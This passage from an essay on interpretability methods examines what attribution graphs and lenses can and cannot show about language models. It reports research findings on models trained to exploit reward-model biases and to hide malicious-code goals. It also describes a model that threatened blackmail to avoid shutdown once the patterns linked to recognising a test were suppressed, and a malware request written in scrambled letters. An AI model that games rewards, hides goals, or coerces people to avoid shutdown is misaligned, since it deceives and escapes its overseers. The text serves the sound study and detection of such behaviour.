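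Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that every explanation depends on prior assumptions. They give the example of sparse autoencoders, a common tool for extracting features, whose users assume that only a few concepts are active at a time and that each corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. They think some such assumptions are unavoidable because no method can separate out a network's concepts without them.

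The best reply to Pafla and colleagues is that experiments can test the labels researchers choose. If the Texas features had nothing to do with Texas, there would be no reason to expect the answer "Sacramento" when California features replaced them. The result shows that the label captures something, but not that it is exactly right. "Texas", "Texas government" and "the state that contains Dallas" all predict the same result. Further questions can narrow the choice, as the four questions about France did. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their labels are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active.

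Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for an internal part of a model, which philosophers call the vehicle, and for what that part stands for, which they call the content. The Dallas experiments are strong evidence that certain vehicles affect the answer, but weaker evidence that the content of those vehicles is exactly "Texas".

Pafla and colleagues raise a further objection about the people who use a model. They imagine a clinic that scores patients with chest pain: 1 point for an abnormal heart tracing, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a sign of heart damage), half a point for being over 65, and minus 1 for a clear cause outside the heart. Patients who score 2 or more see a heart specialist the same day. A 70-year-old with an abnormal tracing and no other cause scores 1.5, and a nurse can see that a raised troponin result would make it 2.5. A chatbot might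 give fluent reasons for its advice that don't reliably show what would change it. An attribution graph for one prompt wouldn't reliably show the nurse this either. That is a good reason not to offer such graphs to nurses, but it doesn't make the graphs false, and Pafla and colleagues accept that many explanation methods work for experts with well-defined tasks.

### What the graphs leave out

Some of the computation, which Ameisen and colleagues call "dark matter", never appears in a graph in a readable form. In one test, a user asked for malicious software in scrambled letters and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. This is a problem for using the method for safety, because people who try to misuse a model often write unusual prompts.

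The method also copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. When Haiku chose "1945" from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed features that mark option B as correct. It didn't show how the model identified the right date, because that step depends on the attention patterns.

Defenders can reply that an incomplete account may still be true, and they are right if they claim only what they found. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature for these biases was active in 100 of 100 short dialogues, but in only 1 of 100 cases when the same text appeared without the dialogue format. Inhibiting the bias features reduced the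 chance of the extra verse from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent. The features were therefore a cause of the behaviour, but the remaining 12 per cent may have had other causes.

Another bias favoured chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed to this answer, but the graph showed stronger routes that bypassed them. A researcher who had stopped after finding the bias features would have found a real cause and missed the larger ones. (Suppressing the bias features was still enough to change the answer to "vegetables".)

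### Finding a mechanism and failing to find one

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as "existence proofs". If researchers find a mechanism on a particular prompt and confirm it by intervention, they have good evidence that the model uses it there, no matter how much of the network remains unexplained. The claim that a model never does something is much harder to support, because it covers every input and every part of the network, including the parts that no tool can read.

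Both kinds of finding appear in their study of arithmetic. Haiku had to give the cosine of 23,423 as part of a longer problem. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers say they can't rule out one that their method doesn't reveal. In a second version, the user suggested a final answer to the problem, and the graph showed the model working backwards from that answer to a value that would produce it. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the model's working changed to match, which is good evidence for this mechanism.

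The Jacobian lens can miss information that a model is using. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one. The model then said French when asked to name the language, and it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when it only had to continue the passage, it kept writing in fluent Spanish, so some other part of the network must have been tracking the language. A model may therefore be acting on a concept even when an auditor sees no sign of it through the lens.

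To support a claim that a model has no hidden goal, a researcher needs to know how often her search finds hidden goals that exist. Suppose 10 per cent of models have a hidden goal, and her search never raises a false alarm. If it finds 90 per cent of hidden goals, a clean result lowers the probability that a model has one from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If it finds only 25 per cent, the probability falls to just under 8 per cent, so she has learned little.

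She can estimate the detection rate by planting goals in test models, if the planted goals resemble the ones she is worried about. Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on two models that their colleagues had trained to misbehave, and found suspicious words in both. In a model disposed to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". This is encouraging, but a search that finds only half of all hidden goals would still succeed on both models a quarter of the time.

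Researchers need to test positive readings too. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails. These words alone were only suggestive, but when the researchers switched off the patterns connected with being in a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic concludes that the original good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

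### Judging explanations by their use

Williams and colleagues think philosophers should work regularly with interpretability researchers on problems like these. They give the example of deception detectors, which engineers can't evaluate until they know what counts as deception. A model that repeats a falsehood from its training data may not represent the statement as false or aim to make anyone believe it. Williams and colleagues also argue that researchers should study behaviour and mechanisms together, because the pattern of a model's mistakes can suggest which mechanism to look for.

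Some researchers now judge explanations mainly by what people can do with them. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at safety interventions that researchers can measure on proxy tasks, from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete understanding. Like Segerie, they ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to deal with the dangerous failures that behavioural methods miss.

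Gurnee and colleagues ran a practical test of their own account. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say later, training it to say certain things later should affect how it reasons now. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, which the training had not directly targeted. Removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement. This is better evidence than a set of plausible labels, because the researchers used their account to predict a result that could easily have failed to appear.

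A useful intervention can rest on a wrong explanation. Suppose an engineer suppresses a feature labelled "deception" and the model makes fewer false statements. The feature might instead have made the model more willing to assert anything. If so, suppressing it would also reduce the number of true statements, which she could check by counting them. She should also compare the intervention with simpler methods, such as further training on honest answers.

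How precise an explanation needs to be also depends on its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while a guarantee about a critical system may require a very exact one. They add that explaining a single network may not be enough when it is part of a larger system. For example, if a lender's AI assistant searches the web and queries several other networks before recommending that a loan be refused, an engineer could trace every step inside one network and still not know why the system recommended refusal.
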